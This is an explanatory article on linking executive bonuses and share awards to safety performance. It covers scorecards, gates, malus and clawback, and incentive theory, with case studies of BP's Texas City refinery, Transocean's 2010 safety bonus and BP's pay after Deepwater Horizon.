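# Tying executive pay to safety performance

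## How executive pay is built and where a safety measure enters it

Safety-linked executive pay ties part of what a company's most senior managers earn to the company's safety record. It is most common in oil and gas, mining, chemicals and utilities, where boards usually base a modest share of the annual bonus on injuries, spills or precautions. Companies in aviation and software have adopted versions of it, and some people now propose it for the heads of companies that develop artificial intelligence.

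Executives decide on budgets, staffing and schedules, and most of their pay rises with profit and the share price. A precaution costs money this year, while the accident it guards against might never happen, so executives paid this way have a reason to put it off. Supporters of tying pay to safety want the safety payment to correct this. Critics answer that the sums are too small to matter, or that people respond by improving the recorded figures without reducing the hazards.

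### The parts of executive pay

The head of a large listed company usually receives a fixed salary, an annual bonus that depends on that year's results, and a yearly grant of shares. The shares "vest", or become the executive's own, only after several years, and the number that vests often depends on results over that time. Ovintiv, an oil and gas producer, describes this structure in *Sustainability-Linked Compensation*, a page on its pay policy. Its safety measure is part of the bonus, which is where most companies put it.

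Financial results dominate both the bonus and the share grant. The *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* (Papineau and Riley, 2025) examined 200 large US companies and found that 88% use an earnings measure in the bonus, where it makes up half the plan on average. Awards that depend on performance make up 62% of the target value of chief executives' long-term pay. Nearly all of these companies measure that performance over three years, and 80% compare their shareholder return with that of other companies.

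Any calculation of an executive's incentives should include the shares they already own, even though those shares are not pay. Someone who holds $100 million of stock gains $1 million if the price rises 1%, whatever the board decides about the bonus. For a founder, these shares can matter far more than anything in the annual pay plan.

The board's compensation committee, which British companies call the remuneration committee, decides on all of this except the existing holdings. Before the year begins, it draws up a scorecard of measures, each with a weight and a target. It also sets a range around each target, from a threshold below which the measure pays nothing to a maximum that often pays double. After the year ends, it judges the results and approves the payment. ConocoPhillips' *Executive management*, for example, describes a scorecard that includes health, safety and environment alongside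 financial results, operations and strategic milestones, and says the committee reviews what shareholders have said about sustainability. Shareholders of US listed companies also cast an advisory vote on pay, and firms called proxy advisers recommend how to vote.

### What a safety measure counts

Safety professionals divide measures into lagging and leading indicators. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as injuries, days lost or spills. A leading indicator counts precautions, such as on-time inspections, staff reports of hazards and near misses, and repairs of known faults.

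The lagging indicator companies use most is the recordable injury rate. Under US rules, an injury is recordable if, roughly, it needs more than first aid or keeps the worker from normal duties. The usual formula, given in ConocoPhillips' *AXPC ESG metrics template*, multiplies the number of recordable cases by 200,000 and divides by the hours worked. Because 100 people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work 200,000 hours in total, the rate is roughly the number of injuries per 100 full-time workers a year. A company with 30 recordable injuries in 20 million hours has a rate of 0.3. Some companies use a different base. The Norwegian energy company Equinor had 2.3 recordable injuries per million hours in 2025, or 0.46 per 200,000, according to CE Report's *Equinor reduces serious incident frequency*.

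Injury rates mostly describe harm to individuals, such as falls, cuts and strains. A bonus that depends only on the injury rate therefore leaves out process safety, which is the prevention of explosions, fires and large releases of dangerous material. Process safety depends on things like pressure valves, corrosion checks and alarm systems. Equinor counts oil and gas leaks separately from injuries and grades each leak by its rate of discharge. It had six leaks in 2025 and seven in 2024, while its injury rate did not change. JPT's *Equinor reports increase in safety for 2025* adds that the company reported no incident with the potential for a major accident.

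WorldatWork, an association of pay specialists, recommends that companies reward leading indicators and keep lagging ones for oversight. Workers have a reason to hide an injury if reporting it could cost their team its bonus, but they don't lose money by reporting a hazard when the plan pays for such reports. WorldatWork also argues that people control precautions more fully than they control outcomes. This argument is weakened by the fact that people also control how carefully they inspect, and a careless inspection can still earn a point on a scorecard.

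### Five ways to include safety

Companies most often tie pay to safety through a weighted measure in the bonus scorecard. The committee may give the injury rate its own target and, say, 10% of the bonus, or it may bundle safety with other goals under one weight. Tonello, Hodgson and Jones, in *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*, found that large US companies more often give employee health and safety its own target and weight, but tend to bundle emissions and staff diversity. A separate weight lets outsiders work out how much money depended on safety.

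With a multiplier, the committee first calculates the whole bonus from financial results and then multiplies it by a safety factor, perhaps between 0.8 and 1.2. The safety result therefore matters most in years when profits are high. Pay consultants class safety as an environmental, social and governance (ESG) measure. Among companies using ESG measures, only 8% used a multiplier and 41% used a scorecard, according to an earlier count by the consultants Semler Brossy, summarised in the Center On Executive Compensation's *70% of S&P 500 Companies Now Tie ESG to Pay*.

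A gate is a condition that the company must meet before it pays any of the bonus or share award, such as a year without a fatality or without a major release of gas. Meeting the condition adds nothing to an executive's pay, but missing it forfeits the whole bonus or award.

Discretion is the committee's power to raise or lower the amount the formula gives. It lets directors respond to an accident that the scorecard did not cover, or forgive one. Hodgson and Jones, in *What Companies Reward*, a study for the Conference Board, a business research group, insist that discretion is a judgement about results and should not be presented as a measure of performance. Investors share some of that suspicion. When the proxy adviser ISS opposed the pay plans of six US oil and gas companies in 2026, its reasons included significant discretion in the bonus, according to Meridian Compensation Partners' *Industry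 Update Energy August 2026* (2026).

Malus and clawback apply after the year is over. Malus cancels pay the executive has not yet received, such as unvested shares, and clawback takes back pay already received. Both suit hazards that stay hidden for years, because a committee can still act once the investigation is complete.

US stock exchanges require every listed company to have a policy for clawing back executive pay after an accounting restatement, which is a correction of published accounts. According to *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, the US securities regulator's guide to its Rule 10D-1, the company must recover any pay executives received beyond what the corrected figures would have given them, for the three preceding financial years. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) points out that the rule covers only pay that depends on a financial reporting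 measure. A bonus for a low injury rate is therefore not covered, even if the injury figures turn out to be false.

The rule remains in force. On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed a broad revision of pay disclosure that would reduce what companies publish about clawbacks, but Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) confirms that the duty to recover pay would not change. A company that wants to take back pay after an explosion has to provide for that in its own policy. Papineau and Riley found that 83% of their 200 companies have clawback terms that go beyond the mandatory rule by adding triggers or by covering more employees or types of pay. That figure does not show how many of the companies could recover pay after a safety failure.

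### A worked example

Suppose a chief executive has a salary of $1.5 million, a target bonus of $2.25 million and a yearly share grant of $12 million, for total target pay of $15.75 million. The board ties 15% of the bonus to safety, which is a fairly high weight for a large company.

Safety then determines 15% of $2.25 million, or $337,500, which is about 2% of target pay. If poor safety results reduce this part to zero, a 3% rise in the value of the share grant more than makes up the loss by adding $360,000. Even this comparison overstates the weight of the safety measure, because an executive whose grants take three years to vest holds about three of them at a time. A 3% rise on $36 million of unvested shares is worth $1.08 million.

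Paying executives in shares already gives them some incentive for safety, because a disaster can wreck the share price. But most neglected precautions never lead to a disaster, and when one does, the executive may already have left the job.

The other methods change the sum a good deal, as the table shows for the same executive. The table uses target values for all amounts and ignores share price changes before the penalty.

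| How safety enters | Loss after a failed safety year | Rise in one year's share grant that offsets the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15% weight in the bonus | $337,500 | 2.8% |
| Multiplier of 0.8 on the whole bonus | $450,000 | 3.75% |
| Gate on the bonus | $2.25 million | 18.75% |
| Committee discretion over the bonus | Anything from nothing to $2.25 million | Up to 18.75% |
| Gate on the bonus and that year's share grant | $14.25 million | None, as the grant is gone |
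| Malus on three unvested share grants | $36 million | None, as the grants are gone |

The large figures at the bottom should be weighted by their probability. Executives lose money through malus only if a serious failure occurs, it comes to light before the shares vest, and the committee decides to act. An executive who puts the chance of all three at 1% faces an expected loss of $360,000, about the same as the loss from missing the ordinary bonus measure once. Risk-averse executives will fear losing $36 million more than this average suggests, but hardly at all if no committee they know of has ever used malus.

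### What incentive theory predicts

The economics of incentive contracts gives boards two reasons to be cautious about raising the safety weight until it counts for about as much as the share grant.

One concerns noise. In the standard model an owner cannot see how hard a manager works, only a measure that combines the manager's effort with luck. The owner pays a fixed sum plus a share of the measured result. A larger share draws out more effort, but it also makes the manager's income swing with events that nobody at the company controls, and a manager who dislikes risk has to receive extra pay for bearing it. The best share balances the two effects. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, derives it in a form that reduces, when the cost of effort follows a simple quadratic curve, to

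best bonus share = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

where r is the manager's aversion to risk, c is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the measure. With no noise the share is 1, and the manager keeps the full value of any improvement. If r times c equals 1, a noise variance of 1 cuts the share to a half and a variance of 9 cuts it to a tenth. A noisy measure earns a weak incentive. Injury rates are noisy at all but the largest companies, and for disasters the problem is worse: a plant that might explode once in 50 years will usually get through the year whether or not anyone maintains it.

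The other reason is that executives have more than one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended the model to a worker who divides attention between several tasks. Strong incentive pay for a task the owner can measure well draws attention away from one the owner measures badly. The paper gives the example of a schoolteacher who earns a bonus for test scores and stops teaching whatever the test leaves out.

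Their result also shows how much to reduce the incentive on the measured task. Suppose growth is measured and safety is not, and an extra hour on growth is worth $100 to the company but displaces half an hour of safety work, which is worth $150 an hour. The hour's net value is $25, so the growth incentive should shrink to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, even if the company can measure growth perfectly. If safety work is worth more than $200 an hour, the company should not reward growth at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured task is essential and attention to one task is taken entirely from the other.

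Holmström explains in the lecture that an owner therefore has two ways to get more of a badly measured activity. The owner can pay for it using whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the incentive pay for the competing task so that neglecting the first is less profitable. In the worked example, a smaller or slower-vesting share grant might do more for safety than a larger safety bonus, and it gives nobody a reason to hide injuries. Holmström mentions BP before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill as a probable case of the problem, because the company pushed its exploration arm hard for easily counted results.

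How far this result applies to chief executives is debatable. It assumes that growth and safety compete for an executive's attention. Where they support each other, as when good maintenance also keeps a plant running, the same model implies a stronger reward for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is easier to believe of a salaried chief executive than of a commission salesman, yet they consider the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over periods of up to about a year. Weakening the reward for growth also has a drawback, because shareholders want growth. Even with these qualifications, a board cannot judge a safety bonus without looking at everything else it pays for.

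Holmström discusses a result by the economist James Mirrlees that is also relevant to gates and malus. In it, the owner pays a flat wage and imposes a severe penalty only when the outcome is extremely bad. Under some assumptions this works almost perfectly, because an extreme outcome is overwhelming evidence of neglect and a careful manager will almost never suffer the penalty. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, because a sharp cut-off invites manipulation near the line. A salesperson who has reached the monthly target, for example, holds further orders back for the next month. Similarly, a manager one injury short of losing the whole bonus has a strong motive to classify the next injury as first aid. Once the manager has failed the gate, that year's bonus no longer rewards care.

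Holmström's work also helps in choosing between leading and lagging indicators. Adding a measure improves a contract only if it provides new information about what the manager did. Completed inspections, a leading indicator, may well do so in a year without accidents, when lagging indicators show little. But he warns against choosing a measure because employees can control it. Such measures often cover only part of the job, and a company that pays heavily for them can get a lot of activity of little value.

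### How common safety measures are

Counts of safety measures are harder to find than counts of ESG measures as a whole, which also cover carbon emissions, staff diversity and cyber security. In 2025, 76% of companies in the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, used at least one ESG measure in executive pay, according to figures from the consultancy WTW in 401(k) Specialist's *Businesses Integrate ESG Metrics, Avoid DEI in Incentive Plans*. Safety measures are much less common. Meridian Compensation Partners' *ESG Incentive Practices at S&P 500 Companies* (2024) puts employee health and safety at 22%, but its slides are inconsistent about the base. If the figure refers only to companies with some social measure, as one slide indicates, the share of the whole index is nearer 15%.

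Dangerous industries use safety measures in executive pay more than other industries do. Pearl Meyer (2025), a pay consultancy, found that at least about 40% of US oil and gas producers use safety as a measure in the annual bonus, and that oilfield service companies rely on it more.

Recent figures on weights also cover broader categories than safety. Hodgson and Jones report that S&P 500 companies that combine financial and non-financial measures in the bonus typically give the non-financial ones about 30% of the weight. In energy and utilities the share exceeds one third, but it covers environmental performance, reliability of supply and other operating goals as well as safety. Fortune's *Executive bonuses increasingly tied to ESG* (2024) reported a WTW median of 20% of the bonus for all ESG measures combined. WorldatWork cites reports of a higher weight, about 25% for occupational health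 and safety, in some plans at the chemical company BASF.

These proportions have changed little in a decade. A 2014 study by the research firm GMI Ratings found that companies most often based 5% to 10% of the bonus on a factor such as worker safety, and up to a quarter or a third on a scorecard that combined several factors. EHS Daily Advisor's *Incentivizing Safety*, which reported those weights, also reported that more than 90% of energy and utility companies linked chief executives' bonuses to environment, health and safety. But only 16% of S&P 500 companies named the specific measures they used, most often the recordable injury rate, according to a companion article in EHS Daily Advisor.

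Almost all of this money is in the annual bonus. In *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continues*, Summers, Kuk and colleagues (2026) found that only 10% of companies in the United States and Canada had ESG measures in their long-term plans, against 70% in Europe. American utilities are an exception, at 57% in Meridian's count. Long-term plans, the largest part of an American executive's pay, therefore usually carry no safety condition apart from any malus terms the company has written.

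Summers and colleagues also found that ESG measures in North American bonus plans paid 128% of target on average, compared with 109% for financial measures. In the worked example, a safety measure that paid at this rate would give the executive $432,000 instead of the target $337,500. The average covers every kind of ESG measure, and a closer analysis found that environmental measures, which are more often numerical, paid less than social and governance ones. The high average still suggests that committees set easy targets or judge results leniently, and investors told the same researchers that they doubted the rigour of such goals.

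Outsiders may soon find these schemes harder to follow. The SEC's proposal of November 2026 would limit the main pay disclosures to the chief executive and the finance chief, and cut the required topics in a company's discussion of pay from seven to three. It would also abolish the separate disclosure on whether pay policies encourage risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Securities And Exchange Commission Proposes Executive Compensation Disclosure Overhaul* (2026). Other proposals from May 2026 would exempt roughly 81% of reporting companies from publishing the discussion of pay. The SEC is taking comments on the November proposal until 19 January 2027.

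## Injury-rate bonuses before and after two disasters, at Texas City and Transocean

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The refinery's bonus plan had a single safety measure, the recordable injury rate, which was better than it had ever been at the site. In April 2010 an explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and BP had hired. Transocean still paid its executives a safety bonus for 2010 and told shareholders that, on its two chosen measures, the year was its best ever for safety. Both companies based the bonus on injuries to individuals, but the danger was in process safety, meaning the control of flammable liquid at the refinery and of oil and gas under pressure in the well.

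### How BP paid for safety at Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes BP's Variable Pay Plan in its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP's refining executives in London approved the payouts. Measures of "cost leadership" made up 50% of the bonus and safety made up 10%. For 2003 and 2004, the safety part depended entirely on the recordable injury rate. If the cost part could pay more than its target, a cost score 20% above target would have offset the loss of the whole safety part.

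BP also set managers' annual bonuses through performance contracts. Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight, and health, safety and environment together usually carried less than 20%. The safety measures were deaths, injuries that kept people off work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, and none covered process safety.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that the year had started with what might be the best safety performance yet. Three workers had died at the site in 2004, one in a fall and two from burns. BP's version of the injury rate counted each death as one case, the same as an injury. The refinery employed about 1,800 people, so if each worked 2,000 hours a year, one more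 death or injury raised the rate by about 0.06.

The three deaths did not reduce the bonus either. The top manager thanked supervisors for safety efforts that had persuaded the London executive in charge of refining to raise the site's bonus scores. The executive could have used discretion to correct a formula that did not reflect a bad year, but used it to raise the result instead.

### The warnings in the process data

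The explosion happened as operators restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet, and at one point it showed 7.9 feet when the liquid was 158 feet deep. The liquid overflowed through relief valves into a 1950s-design vent system, which had no flare to burn it off, and sprayed out of the stack. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around temporary trailers. The nearest trailer was 121 feet from the base of the vent system.

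A gauge with too short a range and an old vent stack injure nobody until they fail, so neither hazard affected the injury rate. But in the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's startups. Flammable material had also escaped from the stack in eight serious earlier incidents, only two of which the company had investigated as safety matters.

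BP also had figures for the whole refinery, which recorded 399 losses of containment, or escapes of material from pipes and vessels, in 2002 and 607 in 2004. If such leaks happen independently of one another, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30 between two such years, but the actual difference was 208. Staff also tracked the completion of process safety tasks, such as repairs that an audit had called for. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%.

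The completion rate was part of the bonus formula until BP removed it in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said that the rate had fallen since then. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether the bonus changed conduct at Texas City, but the fall has two possible explanations. People may have stopped doing the work once it no longer counted toward their bonuses. Or the earlier 95% may have partly reflected work that was recorded but never done. An internal study in 2002, when the recorded rate was at its highest, found many inspections overdue and warned of a major accident, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes a habit at the site of ticking off safety tasks that nobody had done. Under either explanation the bonus affected the recorded rate, but the evidence doesn't show how much it affected the plant itself.

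A BP vice president told investigators that senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Three BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had warned in a published article that counts of days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. The article followed a large fire and two other serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000.

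Meanwhile, BP set a target in 1999 of cutting the refinery's budget by 25%. In late 2004 its refining executives asked for another 25% cut, and the refinery's top manager got less than half of that money restored. Consultants who surveyed the site shortly before the explosion reported that managers paid close attention to individual safety because it "counted" for or against them while they were in post, but that putting off spending on equipment was more acceptable because the consequences might come after they had left. This is the pattern in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, except that here both tasks, protecting individuals and maintaining equipment, were called safety.

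Staff at the site may also have under-reported incidents. A BP team that investigated a $30 million fire there in March 2004 concluded that the site's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. The site's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. Both documents make a record-low injury rate harder to trust, though neither proves that anyone concealed an injury to protect the bonus. The US Government Accountability Office examined the same concern in its review of safety incentive programmes.

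### What the investigators said about pay

One of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's main findings was that BP's rewards favoured personal safety over process safety, but the agency's recommendations did not mention pay. The agency asked BP's board to appoint a director with refinery experience and to make sure executives used both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. It also asked the American Petroleum Institute (the oil industry's trade association) and the United Steelworkers union to write a national standard for such indicators.

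The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, looked more closely at incentives. BP set it up at the Board's urging to examine all five of its US refineries. The panel found that before 2006 neither the performance contracts nor the bonus plans included measures that gave a significant incentive for process safety. It considered this a serious gap because BP relied on these contracts and plans to steer its managers.

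The panel recommended that BP define its process safety expectations and strengthen accountability for process safety at every level, including executive management, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions at BP's U.S. Refineries*. Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion* reported that BP's chief executive, John Browne, accepted the criticism of process safety but defended the company's overall safety record.

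The panel also surveyed the workforce, and the answers were much less reassuring than the injury rate. At Texas City, 33% of operators and 46% of contractors agreed that process safety came second to production in their own work group. At BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, the figures were 42% and 60%. Toledo later had a fatal release and fire, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) discusses alongside Texas City, but this happened too long after the survey to show that the survey had predicted it. The panel ran the survey after the Texas City explosion. Workers might answer less frankly if a manager's bonus depended on the results.

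### Transocean's bonus for 2010

In 2009, the year before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, four Transocean employees died in accidents on the company's rigs. In a letter to shareholders, Transocean (2010) reported these deaths in the same sentence as its best-ever rate of 0.77 recordable incidents per 200,000 hours.

Transocean based the safety part of its executives' 2010 bonuses on two equally weighted measures, according to the *Proxy Statement* it sent to shareholders before its 2011 annual meeting. One was the recordable injury rate, with a target of 0.73. The other was the "total potential severity rate", which reflected how serious incidents could have been. The company wrote that, despite the deaths in the Gulf, 2010 was the "best year in safety performance" in its history by these two measures.

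A rough calculation shows how this was possible. Transocean had about 130 other rigs. If each had 120 workers on a 2,000-hour year, the fleet would work 31.2 million hours, or 156 blocks of 200,000. It would have about 120 recordable cases at the 2009 rate of 0.77 per block, and about 114 at the 2010 target of 0.73. Eleven deaths, counted as one case each, would add only 0.07 to the rate. If injuries on the other rigs fell from 120 to 100, the fleet would finish with 111 cases and a rate of 0.71, beating both the target and the old record. Each injured survivor would add another case, so the other rigs would have to improve somewhat more. The official US injury rate, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes it, excludes deaths, so the 11 would add nothing to it.

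Averaging weakens the severity measure in the same way. If every rig worked the same hours and the Deepwater Horizon scored ten times as badly as a typical rig, the fleet's overall figure would rise by about 7%. An improvement of about 7% on the other rigs would cancel that rise. Because the measures had equal weight, a complete failure on one could also still leave half of the safety payment in place.

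The compensation committee did not have to accept the result. In correspondence that Transocean (2011) published, staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, treated the safety payment as the committee's discretionary decision. They pointed out that the company's explanation to shareholders left out its past injury, severity and fatality figures, and how the Deepwater Horizon's severity score compared with those of the other rigs. In August 2011 the staff again asked for a fuller basis for the claim about the best year, according to a reply from Transocean (2011). Transocean also restated its entire section on executive pay in an amended annual report, its *Form 10-K/A* (2011).

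The public reaction was quicker. In *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, Barr (2011) called the claim the corporate public relations blunder of the year and the apology that followed empty. In *Transocean* (2011), the environmental group SkyTruth was willing to believe the statistics, given the size of the fleet. It objected that the company had apologised for its "insensitive" wording but not for the bonuses, and it urged the executives to give the money to charities helping people on the Gulf coast.

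A gate that cancelled the safety payment after any death at work would have left Texas City with no payment for 2004 and Transocean with none for 2010. Such a rule avoids the offence of paying a safety bonus after people have died, but it does less to prevent the next explosion because it takes effect only after a death.

### Why injury rates say little about explosions

Injuries to individuals and explosions mostly have different causes, so a company can reduce such injuries without lowering the risk of an explosion, as Texas City did. In 2004 the refinery logged 48,000 observations of workers under a programme to correct unsafe behaviour, but the programme did not usually examine process equipment or management decisions.

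Counting explosions over several years wouldn't help much either. If a well-run plant has a 1-in-50 chance of exploding each year and a neglected one has a 1-in-10 chance, the well-run plant has a 90% chance of getting through five years without an explosion, and the neglected plant has a 59% chance. A board would therefore learn very little from five years without an explosion about which kind of plant it owns, and a manager might well be promoted or retire in that time.

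OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high rates, and so gave less attention to sites where a catastrophe was more likely than frequent small accidents. It had not carried out a comprehensive planned inspection of process safety at Texas City before 2005. After the explosion it found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million, then its largest penalty.

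### The case for injury rates and the API 754 standard

There are still good reasons to measure injuries. The Baker Panel did not blame BP for attending to personal safety, since most of the company's injuries were personal-safety injuries, but criticized it for doing so almost to the exclusion of process safety. Driving was involved in 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003, and a bonus for reducing vehicle accidents addresses a hazard that kills people every year. Injury rates are also easy to compare, because US law requires companies to record injuries and they use common definitions. BP had measured itself against its competitors for years.

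The ease of comparing injury rates was a better reason to rely on them before process safety had a common measure. The American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010, Recommended Practice 754 (API 754), in response to a recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board. It sorts process safety events and precautions into four tiers. The first two count releases that have already happened, and the lower two are meant to reveal weaknesses before a release occurs. The table gives Texas City figures for each tier, although BP collected them before the standard existed.

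| Tier | What it covers | What the refinery's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences, such as a death, a major fire or the escape of a large quantity | A ruptured furnace pipe and a $30 million fire in March 2004 |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | 607 losses of containment in 2004, some of which might qualify |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as running equipment outside its safe limits | Liquid above the gauge's range in over three quarters of the tower's startups |
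| 4 | The upkeep of precautions, such as inspections and repairs done on time | 79% of process safety tasks completed in 2004, against a target of 90% |

Companies can publish counts for Tiers 1 and 2 and convert them into rates per 200,000 hours, as they do with injuries. Tiers 3 and 4 are mainly for a site's own use, because plants differ too much in equipment and procedures for a fair comparison.

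Each tier has drawbacks as a basis for pay. A single refinery may go years without a Tier 1 event, which makes the measure nearly as noisy there as a count of explosions. It works better across a company with many plants, though averaging can hide one bad site, as it did at Transocean. Tier 4 figures change every month and respond to effort, but managers report their own, and at Texas City people had ticked off checks on the trailers' location and the startup procedure without doing them properly. A company that pays for completed repairs therefore needs someone outside the bonus plan to check that the repairs were done.

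The weight given to safety also matters. If the Texas City plan had added Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts but kept safety at 10% of the bonus, that small share would have been split between two goals, while cost still decided half the bonus. By the logic of Holmström's model, the refinery could also have paid less for cutting costs, especially in maintenance. Instead, BP added a 25% cut in maintenance spending to the refinery's formal goals in 2004.

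## BP's executive pay after Deepwater Horizon

In October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, told staff by e-mail that only safety would count towards their bonuses for the last quarter of the year. BP usually also rewarded operating and financial results, and it kept those measures for the first three quarters, according to Censky's *BP to base bonuses on safety*. Process Engineering's *BP reward scheme misses the point* (2010) reported that safety had counted for 15% of the directors' bonuses for 2009. If staff bonuses used the same weight, the safety-only quarter raised safety's share for 2010 to about 36%.

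BP gave safety more weight and, for three months, stopped rewarding staff for output and savings. Removing such rewards is one of the two remedies Holmström gives for an activity that a company measures badly. But three months is too short for much maintenance to show up in the results. A short period also gives staff more reason to work on figures they can improve quickly, such as recorded injuries, than on the condition of pipes and valves.

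### The bonuses for 2010

BP's remuneration committee dropped its usual formula for the directors' 2010 bonuses. DeAnne Julius, who chaired it, said the scale and impact of the accident overrode the normal measures, and the committee paid nothing for the group's overall results. Tony Hayward, the chief executive until October, and Andy Inglis, the former head of exploration and production, received no bonus, though each left with a year's salary. Dudley chose to forgo his bonus, according to SBS's *BP blocks bonuses for executives*. The directors' share awards for 2008 to 2010 also paid nothing.

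Two directors did receive bonuses, because the committee judged that they had beaten the targets for their own parts of the company. Byron Grote, the finance chief, received $621,000, and Iain Conn, the head of refining and marketing, received £310,500, according to The Independent's *BP bonuses for two directors despite US oil disaster*. Fox Business' *BP denies bonuses to top executives after spill* reported that these bonuses were about 90% lower than those for 2009.

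City AM's *BP cancels its bonuses after Gulf disaster* gave lower figures, $207,000 and £104,000. Each is a third of the sum in The Independent. BP split its bonuses into thirds, some paid in cash and some in shares, so City AM probably counted only one third. It also described Grote's payment as 30% of his bonus. In 2014 Conn's division still determined 30% of his bonus and group results the other 70%, so the committee seems to have cancelled the part based on group results and paid the rest.

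Accounts of Dudley's pay also differ. The Independent put his 2010 package at $1.7 million, while BP (2015) later reported $7.7 million, including his pension. On the same basis, Hayward received £3.9 million for the year of the disaster, with no bonus.

### The safety condition on deferred shares

BP's directors had to take at least a third of each bonus in shares that BP held back for three years, and they could choose to defer another third. BP matched every deferred share with a free one. From 2010 it attached a safety condition to the deferred and matching shares.

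At the end of the three years, the committee checked whether safety and environmental performance had materially deteriorated or major incidents had occurred. If either revealed underlying weaknesses in how BP managed safety and the environment, the committee could release only some of the shares, or none. It took advice from the board's safety committee. There was no numerical threshold, so the directors had discretion over whether to withhold shares.

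Far more money depended on this condition than on the safety measures in the annual bonus. Dudley deferred two thirds of his 2011 bonus, and in February 2015 he received shares worth $3.4 million, including the matching shares and dividends. These shares made up 22% of his total pay for 2014.

The committee released the shares from both the 2010 and the 2011 bonuses in full. Conn had deferred a third of his 2010 bonus, or £103,500, and received shares worth £242,000. Grote had deferred two thirds, or $414,000, and received shares worth about $890,000 at that day's price. BP had cut the bonuses sharply after the disaster, but the amounts these two directors deferred had more than doubled in value by the time they received the shares.

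These tests were easy to pass. The three-year period for the 2010 bonus began in January 2011, so BP would have failed only if its performance deteriorated from an already poor level or another major incident exposed weak management. A serious accident was not enough by itself if the committee judged the management systems sound. The condition also did not cover some senior people. Brian Gilvary, who became finance chief in 2012, still held deferred shares from his earlier job below the board, and these had no performance condition.

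BP stopped granting matching shares after the 2016 bonus. Its 2017 policy let the committee apply malus after a material safety failure, but did not list such a failure as a reason for clawback. The current policy allows both. In 2023, BP applied malus and clawback to Bernard Looney, who had left as chief executive after failing to disclose relationships with colleagues, a matter unrelated to safety.

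### Missed targets and higher pay in 2014

By 2014 safety performance determined 30% of the annual bonus, twice its weight before the disaster. BP divided this equally among leaks (losses of containment), Tier 1 process safety events and the recordable injury rate. In the table, 100 points means the bonus was on target, and total pay includes pension.

| Year | Safety measures and weights | Safety target | Result | Safety payout | Chief executive's total pay |
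|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Formula set aside | None applied | Deepwater Horizon | No bonus for group results | Hayward £3.9m, Dudley $7.7m |
| 2014 | Leaks 10%, Tier 1 events 10%, injury rate 10% | Improvement of 3% to 10% | 246 leaks, 28 Tier 1 events, injury rate of 0.307 | 14 of a possible 60 points | Dudley $15.3m |
| 2015 | Same as 2014 | Further improvement | Maximum score on all three | 60 of a possible 60 points | Dudley $19.6m |
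| 2025 | Tier 1 events 7.5%, Tier 2 events 7.5% | 6 Tier 1 and 30 Tier 2 events | 5 Tier 1 and 22 Tier 2 events | 26 of a possible 30 points | Auchincloss £5.3m |

BP missed all three safety targets in 2014. It reduced leaks and injuries by less than planned, and its Tier 1 result was too poor to earn any payout. Yet Dudley's pay rose by 25%, from $10.2 million to $12.7 million, or by 5% with his pension included.

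Dudley's pay rose even though his total bonus, including the part he deferred, fell by 14% to $3.0 million. The rise came from $3.4 million of shares from his 2011 bonus, which the committee had released partly on the ground that safety was improving. He had received no such payment in 2013 because he had taken no bonus for 2010.

The missed safety targets cost Dudley about $438,000, because safety fell 16 points short of target on the 2014 score and each point was worth about $27,400. But BP generated $32.8 billion of operating cash flow against a target of $30 billion, which earned 16 points more than target and made up the whole loss.

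BP's long-term share plan used the same three safety measures, which accounted for 11% of the award. BP measured them over three years instead of one and asked for an improvement of 10% to 15%. Tier 1 events had fallen by 62%, leaks by 32% and the injury rate by 15%, so this part paid its maximum, worth about $1.2 million to Dudley on BP's preliminary figures. BP had paid nothing for the 2014 total of 28 Tier 1 events under the one-year plan, but the same total counted towards the maximum payout under the three-year plan.

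Both results are defensible. Tier 1 events were far less common than in 2011, but BP had wanted a bigger improvement in 2014. The three-year comparison favored the directors, though, because it started from the high numbers just after the disaster.

### The 2015 bonus and the shareholder vote

The Independent reported that BP lost $6.5 billion in 2015 and announced thousands of job cuts. BP also gave its directors the maximum score on all three safety measures. Dudley's total pay rose by about 20%, from $16.4 million to $19.6 million.

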